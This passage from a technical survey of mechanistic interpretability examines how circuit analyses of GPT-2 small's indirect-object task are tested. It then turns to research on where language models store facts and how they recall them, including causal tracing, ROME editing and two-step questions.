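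The pointer comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a name in a different position lowered the score almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. If the model carried the repeated name forward and compared it with the candidates, changing the name should have had a large effect.

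This account covers only the attention heads. GPT-2 small could do the task without any one MLP except the first, but removing all the later MLPs together reversed the score to −1.1, so they do something necessary that the circuit doesn't explain.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it. The circuit scored within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, making it 87% *faithful*. (An appendix gives the complete circuit a score of 2.62, which would make it 74% faithful.) But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better explanation, even though it leaves out heads the model uses.

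The researchers' *completeness* test removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compares the average scores $F$:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough for a score of 3.5, and a proposed circuit includes only one. Removing that copy reduces the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's score at 3.5.

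When the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuits, the 26-head circuit still scored close to the model, but the 13-head circuit matched it clearly less well. They then searched for the sets whose removal produced the largest gaps, and found a gap of 3.09 between the larger circuit and the model, or 87% of the original score. The smaller circuit had similarly large gaps. These sets mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers could not explain what was missing.

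The *minimality* test checks whether removing each head changes the score after some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but a change of only 1% of the original score was enough to pass. Removing one of the backup heads, for example, lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41.

Faithfulness also compares averages, which can hide errors. If the model scores 6 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 1 and 6, their averages match even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. This matters for GPT-2 small because the standard deviation of its score across prompts was about 40% of the average. The researchers had no good explanation for this variation but suspected that different templates use slightly different circuits.

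### Backup heads and the choice of ablation

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the model's score by only 5%, when it should have ruined the model's performance. When the researchers repeated the path patching without the name movers, they found other heads copying the name, including eight they called backups. Four of the eight attend and copy much like name movers even when the name movers are intact. One of the negative name movers also began to raise the right name's score instead of lowering it.

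Nobody designed this self-repair. The researchers suggest that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts, but they didn't test this.

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. In an early version of the work, the researchers replaced activations with averages over ordinary task prompts, and removing the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have very little effect. Those prompts all contained a repeated name, so the averages still carried the information that a name was repeated. The researchers then switched to averages over prompts with three different names, which removed that information. Zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output. Because a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and the ablation method,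 the scores of two circuits are comparable only if the method was the same.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating the heads outside a circuit doesn't test the routes inside it, because the remaining heads can still influence one another in ways that aren't part of the theory. *Causal scrubbing* tests the routes too, by replacing every input that shouldn't matter if the theory is right with one from another prompt, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test of induction heads.

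One of the circuit's discoverers later ran this test. The first version kept the routes in the circuit diagram and let information pass through any MLP along the way. It preserved 50% of the original score. A stricter version, which kept only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, preserved 22%. Both results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

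Part of the fall from 87% to 50% may come from the replacements. An activation from a random prompt can point to the wrong position, whereas an average mostly lacks specific information. But the fall from 50% to 22% suggests that MLPs between the heads also contribute to the behaviour. The named heads and routes explain a good part of the behaviour, but a complete theory needs more than this diagram shows.

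### A patch that works through an unused direction

The repeated name came either first or second, so one direction in activation space could represent the order. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, finds such a direction by training one until patching along it makes the model behave as though the names had swapped places.

The experiments in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* applied DAS to the MLP in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and to the residual stream after that layer. In the table, removing 100% of the score means that the two names tie on average, and the last column shows how often the model switched to the wrong name:

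| What the experimenters patched | Score removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP did more than patching all of it. The explanation is the one from the toy example with the diagonal patch. The MLP's activation has 3,072 dimensions, but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything. Some *disconnected* direction $v_1$ among them can still differ between the two prompts. A *dormant* direction $v_2$ would affect the output but barely varies on these prompts. Now patch along $v = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. If the prompts differ by $\delta$ along $v_1$, the MLP's output changes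 by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\, W_{out}\, v_2$$

The researchers call this an interpretability illusion. The residual-stream direction mostly passed the same check, and they consider it a genuine part of the circuit.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that changing 4.2% of answers means that DAS found nothing in the MLP. They also point out that the share of the score removed can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the score drops by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov et al. had already responded to this point in the original paper, arguing that several components share the job in GPT-2 small, so three components with an effect this size could together change the answer.

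Their other objection is that the check would reject directions that everyone accepts. Their example is a network from the original paper that turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and has output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so the third number carries the signal. Yet when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, a patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

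This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the standard formula for patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 again, but the supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ then also passes the check. With or without rescaling, the check can't separate good from bad directions in this small network, though in GPT-2 small it did produce very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

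The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues also got about 4% for the MLP, and 70% for the residual stream. What they dispute is whether a path that opens only under intervention counts as an illusion or as a fact about the network. For a theory of what GPT-2 small normally does, the result for the whole MLP matters most. Patching everything in that layer didn't transmit the position, so a successful patch along one direction there is poor evidence that the normal route runs through it. (The MLP could contain two signals that cancel exactly, but the original researchers find this unlikely.)

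Wu and colleagues also found that the position signal was more spread out than the circuit diagram suggests. Patching both S-inhibition heads in layer 8 gave the expected answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% when patching the whole attention output. The two S-inhibition heads in layer 7 may explain some of this, since they still sent the original position.

### A shorter route in smaller models

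GPT-2 small learned this task as a by-product of predicting web text. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLPs on this task alone. The prompts were bare sequences such as "Mary John John", with a marker at each end.

A model with one layer and one head could only guess between the two names. With two heads in the same layer, it was always right. One head mostly wrote the sum of the two names' vectors and the other mostly wrote the difference:

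$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary}$$

Neither head reads the other's output, so this version of the task does not require a chain from duplicate detection to S-inhibition to name moving.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, which did pass information between layers. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93 points, and removing it from the keys lowered it by 27. The abstract describes the composition as mainly query-key, but the larger drops for queries and values suggest that it depends mainly on those two. GPT-2 small's circuit also depends on queries and values. Information enters the S-inhibition heads through their values and the name movers through their queries.

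That resemblance modestly supports the original account. The two-head model neither supports nor contradicts it, because a different network trained on a different task can have a different solution. Every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so these results also don't show how the models would handle new names or longer sentences. But correct answers clearly don't establish which route a model uses, which raises the question of whether the other evidence does.

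### Attention patterns and bracket matching

The indirect-object circuit is intuitively appealing largely because its name movers attend to the name they output. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, closing brackets attended to their openers, an equally intuitive pattern, and blocking that attention ruined the models' accuracy. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can match brackets perfectly without such a pattern.

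Their main theorem is about two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Suppose that, before normalisation, the second layer's attention output is $v$. Insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair into the text, and it becomes

$$v + \beta\,(u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}})$$

where the $u$ terms are what the two brackets contribute. Normalisation then fixes the vector's length. Unless the contributions add up to zero, they swamp $v$ as $\beta$ grows, and the model loses track of which earlier bracket is still open. A model that works at every length must therefore make matched pairs cancel, provided every bracket contributes something to begin with. Wen and colleagues call this the *balance condition*, and they also prove that it is sufficient if the first layer's vectors are distinct enough and the final MLP is large enough.

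*Uniform attention*, which gives all available tokens equal weight, can satisfy the condition, so the model doesn't have to attend to any particular bracket. If "(" contributes $a$, "[" contributes $b$, and their closing brackets contribute $-a$ and $-b$, then the total after "([]" is $a + b - b = a$, so the next closing bracket has to be ")". Wen and colleagues' construction also tracks depth so that the model can identify the most recent open bracket.

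Ordinary training also produces this variety. Two-layer models trained from 40 random starting points solved the task with very different attention patterns. The average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Limiting the architecture by fixing what the first layer passes on reduced the difference to 0.24.

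Given this result, the 59% attention to "Mary" would be weak evidence on its own. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine one component at a time, and they say their criticism doesn't contradict work on complete circuits. The Redwood researchers patched the routes as well as looking at the attention patterns.

### Many circuits, many explanations

A complete circuit may also not be the only one that explains a network's behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

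They deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. XOR has several correct formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and the same neuron can fit more than one gate. The average circuit had 535.8 valid readings.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas and looking for neurons where swapping values between runs had the effect each formula predicted. Both formulas matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether. This is the more worrying result because the test intervenes on internal values instead of checking only the output.

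Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This offers some hope that language models, which use each neuron for far more tasks, have fewer explanations, but nobody can run the exhaustive search on them to check.

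These counts overstate the number of rival theories. A circuit with one harmless extra neuron counts as a separate explanation, and the networks have only two inputs. The circuit search also didn't include a completeness test, which might have eliminated many candidates. Still, two different formulas passed the same intervention test, so the test can't always narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. It does matter for a theory of composition, which is supposed to identify the steps the model takes.

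### When the translation does the work

In DAS, a linear map picks out the direction to swap. But a model might store a variable in a more complicated way, so it seems reasonable to allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if the map can be anything reversible. The experimenter translates the state $h$ with a map $\phi$, replaces some coordinates with the donor's, and translates back:

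$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h),\, \phi(h_{\text{donor}}))\big)$$

They prove that, with no limit on $\phi$, every algorithm for a task passes this test perfectly on every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's order of layers.

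The map can succeed even if the network doesn't represent the repeated name, because the map can do the computation itself. Since the state identifies the whole prompt, $\phi$ can determine which name is repeated and store the answer in one coordinate. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return whichever state makes the network output the desired name.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object task with Pythia models, using an algorithm that determines the order of the names and then picks the answer. A flexible nonlinear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models, and less accurately with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

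The Redwood team's path patching swaps the outputs of whole heads without using a trained map, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does apply to attempts to identify what those outputs represent with a trained map, if the map is flexible enough.

### Restrictions and held-out tests

One defence is to allow only linear maps, which can select and rotate directions but can't carry out a long computation. In Pythia-410M, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned, as we would expect if it were measuring the model. But restricting the map this way means assuming that models store information linearly, and some variables seem to have nonlinear encodings. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result intuitively convincing but admit that they can't justify the intuition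 formally. Their linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned a little of the task too.

Another defence is to test the map on material it has never seen. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map did badly. It had learned something about particular names, not a general procedure for finding the repeated one. Wu and colleagues call for the same kind of test for DAS, since a direction trained and tested on one pair of prompts may work only for that pair. Testing on new prompts isn't enough if they are too similar to the training prompts, because Sutter and colleagues' maps did generalise to unseen prompts that reused the training names.

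New cases are most useful when rival theories predict different results. If GPT-2 small found the subject of the last clause and chose the other name, an extra mention of Mary shouldn't matter. If it looks for repeated names, an extra mention should make it choose the wrong name more often. The Redwood researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names appeared twice. The model then predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts and 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead. This counts against the subject-finding theory, regardless of which heads carry out the computation. But GPT-2 small still chose "Mary" on the other 76.6% of prompts, even though both names were repeated, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how.

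## Where a fact is stored and how it reaches the answer

In the indirect-object task, the answer is in the prompt, and the model only has to pick the right name and copy it. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" doesn't contain "Paris", so the model has to get the answer from its weights.

According to the best-known theory, MLPs in the middle layers store facts as pairs of keys and values. When the vector for "Eiffel Tower" matches a key, the MLP adds the paired value, which contains facts about the tower, to the residual stream. Attention heads then carry the relevant fact to the final position.

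### MLPs as key-value memories

The key-value view comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote an MLP's output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector of weights going into neuron $i$, $v_i$ is the vector of weights coming out of it, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the dot product of $x$ is 2 with the first key and −1 with the second, the output is $2v_1$.

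"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested its claim on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 neurons, the researchers collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as TV shows or phrases ending in "substitutes". The evidence about values was weaker. When the researchers passed each neuron's value through the unembedding matrix, the top token matched the word that followed the neuron's top example for at most about 3.5% of the neurons in a layer. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but it leaves most values unexplained.

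A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the whole MLP was not the top token for any single neuron. So even the study behind the theory doesn't support the idea that each fact has its own neuron.

### Causal tracing

To find out where a model recalls a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed *causal tracing*. It is a form of activation patching in which the receiver is a damaged version of the same prompt. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", it works like this:

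1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation. Suppose "Paris" gets a probability of 0.9.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability falls to, say, 0.1.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore one saved vector, such as the one at "Tower" after layer 15. Suppose the probability rises to 0.5.
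4. Repeat for every layer and token.

The effect of a restored state $h$ is

$$P_{\text{noisy, clean } h}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Paris})$$

which is 0.4 here, or half of what the noise took away.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state helped in two places, the final token in the last layers and the last token of the subject ("Tower") in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that state. At the second, restoring one state recovered up to 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the loss.

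They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Next, they restored an early state but froze the later MLPs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the early state no longer had an effect, so its earlier effect had depended on those MLPs. Freezing attention did not have a similar impact.

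Facts differ in ways these averages don't show. The probability rose to 23.6% on average with the best ten-layer block of MLPs for each prompt, compared with 15.0% with the best single block for all prompts, though choosing the best of many noisy results exaggerates this gap. The decisive token can also vary. For example, the model retrieved the manufacturer of "Windows Media Player" mainly from "Windows".

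### From the subject to the answer

Tracing shows where restored information helps, but not when it moves to the final position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by blocking attention across several neighbouring layers at a time. Stopping the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, such as "is in", at earlier layers cut that probability by 35–45%.

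"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" used the logit lens to find the 50 top-scoring words for the subject's vector, then measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the last subject token, this share rose to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing ten early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

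Geva and colleagues conclude that recall has three steps:

1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject at its last token.
2. The final position collects the relation, such as "is in".
3. Attention heads at the final position use the relation to extract the right fact from the subject.

For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the attention output in at least one layer gave the final answer a higher score than any other token. MLP outputs did so for 31.3%. When attention extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector, so the heads did more than copy the vector's strongest signal.

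The attention heads may store some of the knowledge themselves. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's value and output weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer. These percentages are approximate because the check used the raw token vectors, whereas the heads receive vectors that earlier layers have changed. Still, they count against a strict division in which MLPs store facts and attention only transports them.

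Geva and colleagues acknowledge that in the blocking experiment, information about the subject may reach other positions before the blocked layers, so a drop of 60% doesn't mean that the remaining 40% was independent of the subject.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the first step more closely, using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport Pythia 2.8B could name correctly. For most of them, only the full name indicates the sport, so the model has to combine the first name and surname before it can look up the sport.

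Adding up separate clues from a person's first and last names can't always give the right answer. Suppose Alex Cole and Ben Diaz play basketball, while Alex Diaz and Ben Cole play baseball. Suppose also that each name has a score, and that a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball. The two basketball players' scores add up to Alex + Ben + Cole + Diaz, and so do the two baseball players' scores, so the same sum would have to be both positive and negative. Some nonlinear step has to recognise the combination of first and last name, and MLPs can provide it.

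In Pythia, attention in layers 0 and 1 combined the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turned the combined name into a vector from which a linear readout could extract the sport. Head 20 in layer 16 read the sport from that position. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear readout built from that head's weights kept accuracy at 98%.

The researchers also removed the rest of the prompt and mean-ablated attention from layer 2 on. Accuracy was 85% when they read the sport after layer 6, and up to 94% when they included more MLPs. This is good evidence that a stack of MLPs can do the lookup, but it doesn't explain how the neurons in those layers turn a name into a sport, because the simplified circuit treats the stack as one unit.

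### Early attention in other models

The split between joining the parts of a name and looking it up may also explain conflicting results from newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLPs helped most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention also had a large effect.

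But when they restored a state and kept one component at its noisy value, attention hardly mattered. They applied this test to the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Effect lost without attention | Effect lost without MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

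Choe and colleagues suggest that information bypasses the blocked attention. They then set attention outputs to zero for five layers at a time. In the Qwen-based models, doing this in early layers greatly reduced the share of subject-related words among the top tokens, so Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store much of their factual knowledge in attention.

I think a simpler explanation, that early attention joins the parts of a name, fits at least as well. Removing that attention would then ruin the lookup even if the facts were all in the MLPs. If a restored state already contains the whole name, blocking attention afterwards should do little. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up paper by Meng and colleagues, gives a similar explanation for the early attention effect in GPT-J.

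Related evidence comes from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restoring attention in layer 0 had an effect of 0.238, and restoring the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 had an effect of 0.781. Restoring both gave 0.943, slightly less than the sum, which is what we would expect if restoring attention helps partly by giving the MLPs a better input. The broad pattern of early MLPs at the subject and late attention at the answer also appeared in all four models traced in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

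### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tested whether MLPs store facts by rewriting one. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix $W$ as a table that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. They take the key $k_*$ that the MLP computes at the last subject token, find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and change the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

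where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix. The new matrix then turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and treats every key perpendicular to $k_*$ as before.

After these edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one on nearly 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. The true answer was more probable for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made around layer 18, close to the average peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

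Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match holds for individual facts. If tracing points to layer 5 for one fact and layer 20 for another, each edit should work best in its own layer. They measured edit success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

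For 652 facts in GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. They also measured how well the two factors predict edit success across all the layers tested:

| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. Most of the variation behind the 0.947 was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But tracing also added little for paraphrases and for editing methods with more varied success. Across five editing problems and four methods, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2%. Tracing helped most when the researchers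 trained the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt, the editing problem that most resembles tracing.

### Why the two might disagree

Hase and colleagues think tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact, while editing finds where a change can alter the answer. These places can differ because layers add to a shared stream. Suppose three early layers each add 1 to the score of "Paris". An edit in a later layer that adds 10 to the score of "Rome" changes the answer, even though that layer added nothing to the score of "Paris".

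Hase and colleagues also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers usually does a lot of damage. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any middle MLP could store any fact. That would explain a weak link between tracing and editing within the middle layers, but not why edits also work well outside them.

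Noise in the tracing results may be part of the problem. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. A trace of a single prompt can't be a good guide to where to edit if rewording the prompt can move the result by eight layers.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer another explanation. If recall takes several steps, changing any necessary step can change the answer, wherever the fact itself is. They looked for these steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the method works as follows:

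1. Find the earliest layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" can stay frozen and the model still answers "German".
2. Run the same prompt with "Bill Gates" and save the activations.
3. Feed Merkel's original token vectors directly into the latest layer that still leads to "German". Give the layers in between the activations for Gates.
4. Take that layer's output and jump ahead again, until no more processing is necessary.

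For most facts, the resulting path had several layers with gaps between them and usually ended in the first half of the network or near the middle. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue to later layers, they usually found at least one other path that worked. Ablating a single layer could therefore fail to reveal that layer's normal role, as with the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

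The search takes the longest jump available at every step, so it favours paths that skip layers. The search shows that the model can recall the fact without those layers, but the model may still use them in a normal run. The experimenters also forced the model to take the alternative paths.

### Entity cells and knowledge neurons

Some experiments have traced facts to much smaller parts of a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for "entity cells", which are MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing. In all seven models tested, most of these neurons were in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing one cell stopped the model from recalling facts about that cell's entity but not about others. For most entities, activating one cell was enough to produce correct facts, even when the prompt didn't mention the entity. The causal evidence was less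 clear in other model families.

This may be compatible with distributed storage, because a cell could identify the entity while many later weights supply the facts about it. Suppressing the cell would then stop the model from recalling anything about the Eiffel Tower, even if "Paris" and "iron" came from different layers.

Other researchers have looked for *knowledge neurons*, which supposedly store particular facts. Dai and colleagues identified them in BERT in 2022 using integrated gradients, a method that scores each neuron by how much the answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small.

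Many of the same neurons appeared among the knowledge neurons for nearly every fact. Balogh had separately identified 27 neurons that seemed to track how predictable the next word was, and on average 7.3 of the top 20 knowledge neurons for a prompt were among them. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. If those neurons had stored the answer, zeroing them should have lowered its probability.

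Balogh then tested whether the MLP's neurons could produce the answer on their own. The right token was among the top ten for only 18 of 160 facts, mostly tightly constrained phrases such as a boiling point of 100 degrees "C". For a prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. In a much smaller test, copying the knowledge neurons' activations between prompts about different countries transferred none of five capitals. Balogh concludes that these neurons strengthen or weaken signals that attention has already brought to the final position.

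The results are convincing for the last MLP in GPT-2 small, but they are little evidence for or against the theory that facts are stored in middle layers. The model is small, and its last MLP runs after the layers where tracing and attention-blocking experiments locate the lookup. Balogh also accepts that middle-layer MLPs can promote the right answer. The results better support the conclusion that integrated gradients can give a neuron a high score because it influences the answer, whether or not it stores the fact.

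### Recall routes during training

All of these experiments used fully trained models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced the routes information takes during factual recall in 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and in the final model. They worked backwards from each answer and kept the components whose contributions passed a threshold. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024.

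Heads that contributed throughout the sentence kept that role from one snapshot to the next 95% of the time, compared with 48% for heads that contributed only to the answers of particular facts. In the last snapshot before the final model, the set of these fact-specific heads had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set, where 1 means identical. However, that snapshot came after 838 billion tokens, and training continued to about 2.7 trillion, so the heads had plenty of time to change.

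MLPs looked much steadier than attention heads. We'd expect this if MLPs hold the facts while attention learns new ways to retrieve them. But the comparison is uneven, because Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as one unit and used a higher threshold for MLPs than for heads. As they point out, an MLP could look stable while thousands of its neurons changed roles.

### Which claims about location survive

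*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on building MLPs that store facts, describes the earlier probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs are a place where language models store facts. The strength of this evidence depends on what "place" means.

The best-supported claim is that recall needs early and middle MLPs at the subject tokens. In most of these tests, removing or freezing blocks of these MLPs damaged recall much more than doing the same to attention, and the athlete experiments show why a nonlinear lookup is necessary. There is no comparable evidence that a typical fact needs one particular layer. The main exception is the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which seem necessary for recalling an entity rather than a single fact about it.

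Causal tracing can show that a location is sufficient only when the rest of the prompt is intact. It adds noise only to the subject and leaves "is in" unchanged, so the model still has to process the relation and extract the answer after the vector at "Tower" is restored. Under this condition, a few early layers can often supply what the model needs about the subject, but different sets of layers can do this for the same fact.

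Causal tracing helps choose where to edit a model only on average across facts. It correctly identified the last subject token and the middle MLPs as a good place to try. For a particular fact, Hase and colleagues' results suggest ignoring its trace and using the layer that works best for facts in general.

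## Two-step questions: does a model store each fact twice?

Much of the recall of a fact happens in early and middle MLPs, at the tokens that name the subject. The question "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" never names the mother, so the model must first identify her (as Alice, say). By then, some of the layers that hold facts about Alice may already have run, and later layers can't pass her identity back to them. The model might therefore need a second copy of the facts in later layers. A second copy would take up capacity, so researchers can test this theory by measuring how many facts a model of a given size can learn to combine.

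### Three theories and the storage they need

Suppose there are $N$ people and $R$ relations, such as "mother" and "boss", and that each relation links every person to one person chosen at random. Storing one answer then takes $\log_2 N$ bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. There are $NR$ one-step facts, such as "Bob's mother is Alice", and $NR^2$ two-step questions, since any of the $R$ relations can follow each fact.

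*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) compares three theories of how a model might answer two-step questions. The model could memorise the answer to every question separately. It could use two lookups, $f_2(f_1(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}), \text{boss})$, with $f_1$ in earlier layers and $f_2$ in later ones, so that each needs its own copy of the facts. Or it could use one lookup twice, $f(f(\text{Bob}, \text{mother}), \text{boss})$. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once per token, so it shouldn't be able to reuse a lookup unless it writes down the first answer, "Alice", before going on.

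With 1,000 people and 17 relations, $\log_2 N$ is about 9.97, which gives:

| Theory | Storage | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory | $NR^2 \log_2 N$ | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Two lookups | $2NR \log_2 N$ | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| One lookup, used twice | $NR \log_2 N$ | 170,000 | 85,000 |

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured how many synthetic biographies models could memorise.

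The theories also disagree about which new questions a model can answer. Assume that it has seen both facts as one-step questions:

| Two-step question missing from training | Separate memory | Two lookups | One lookup, used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other two-step questions use "Bob's mother" as the first step and "Alice's boss" as the second | No | Yes | Yes |
| No two-step question uses "Bob's mother" as the first step | No | No | Yes |
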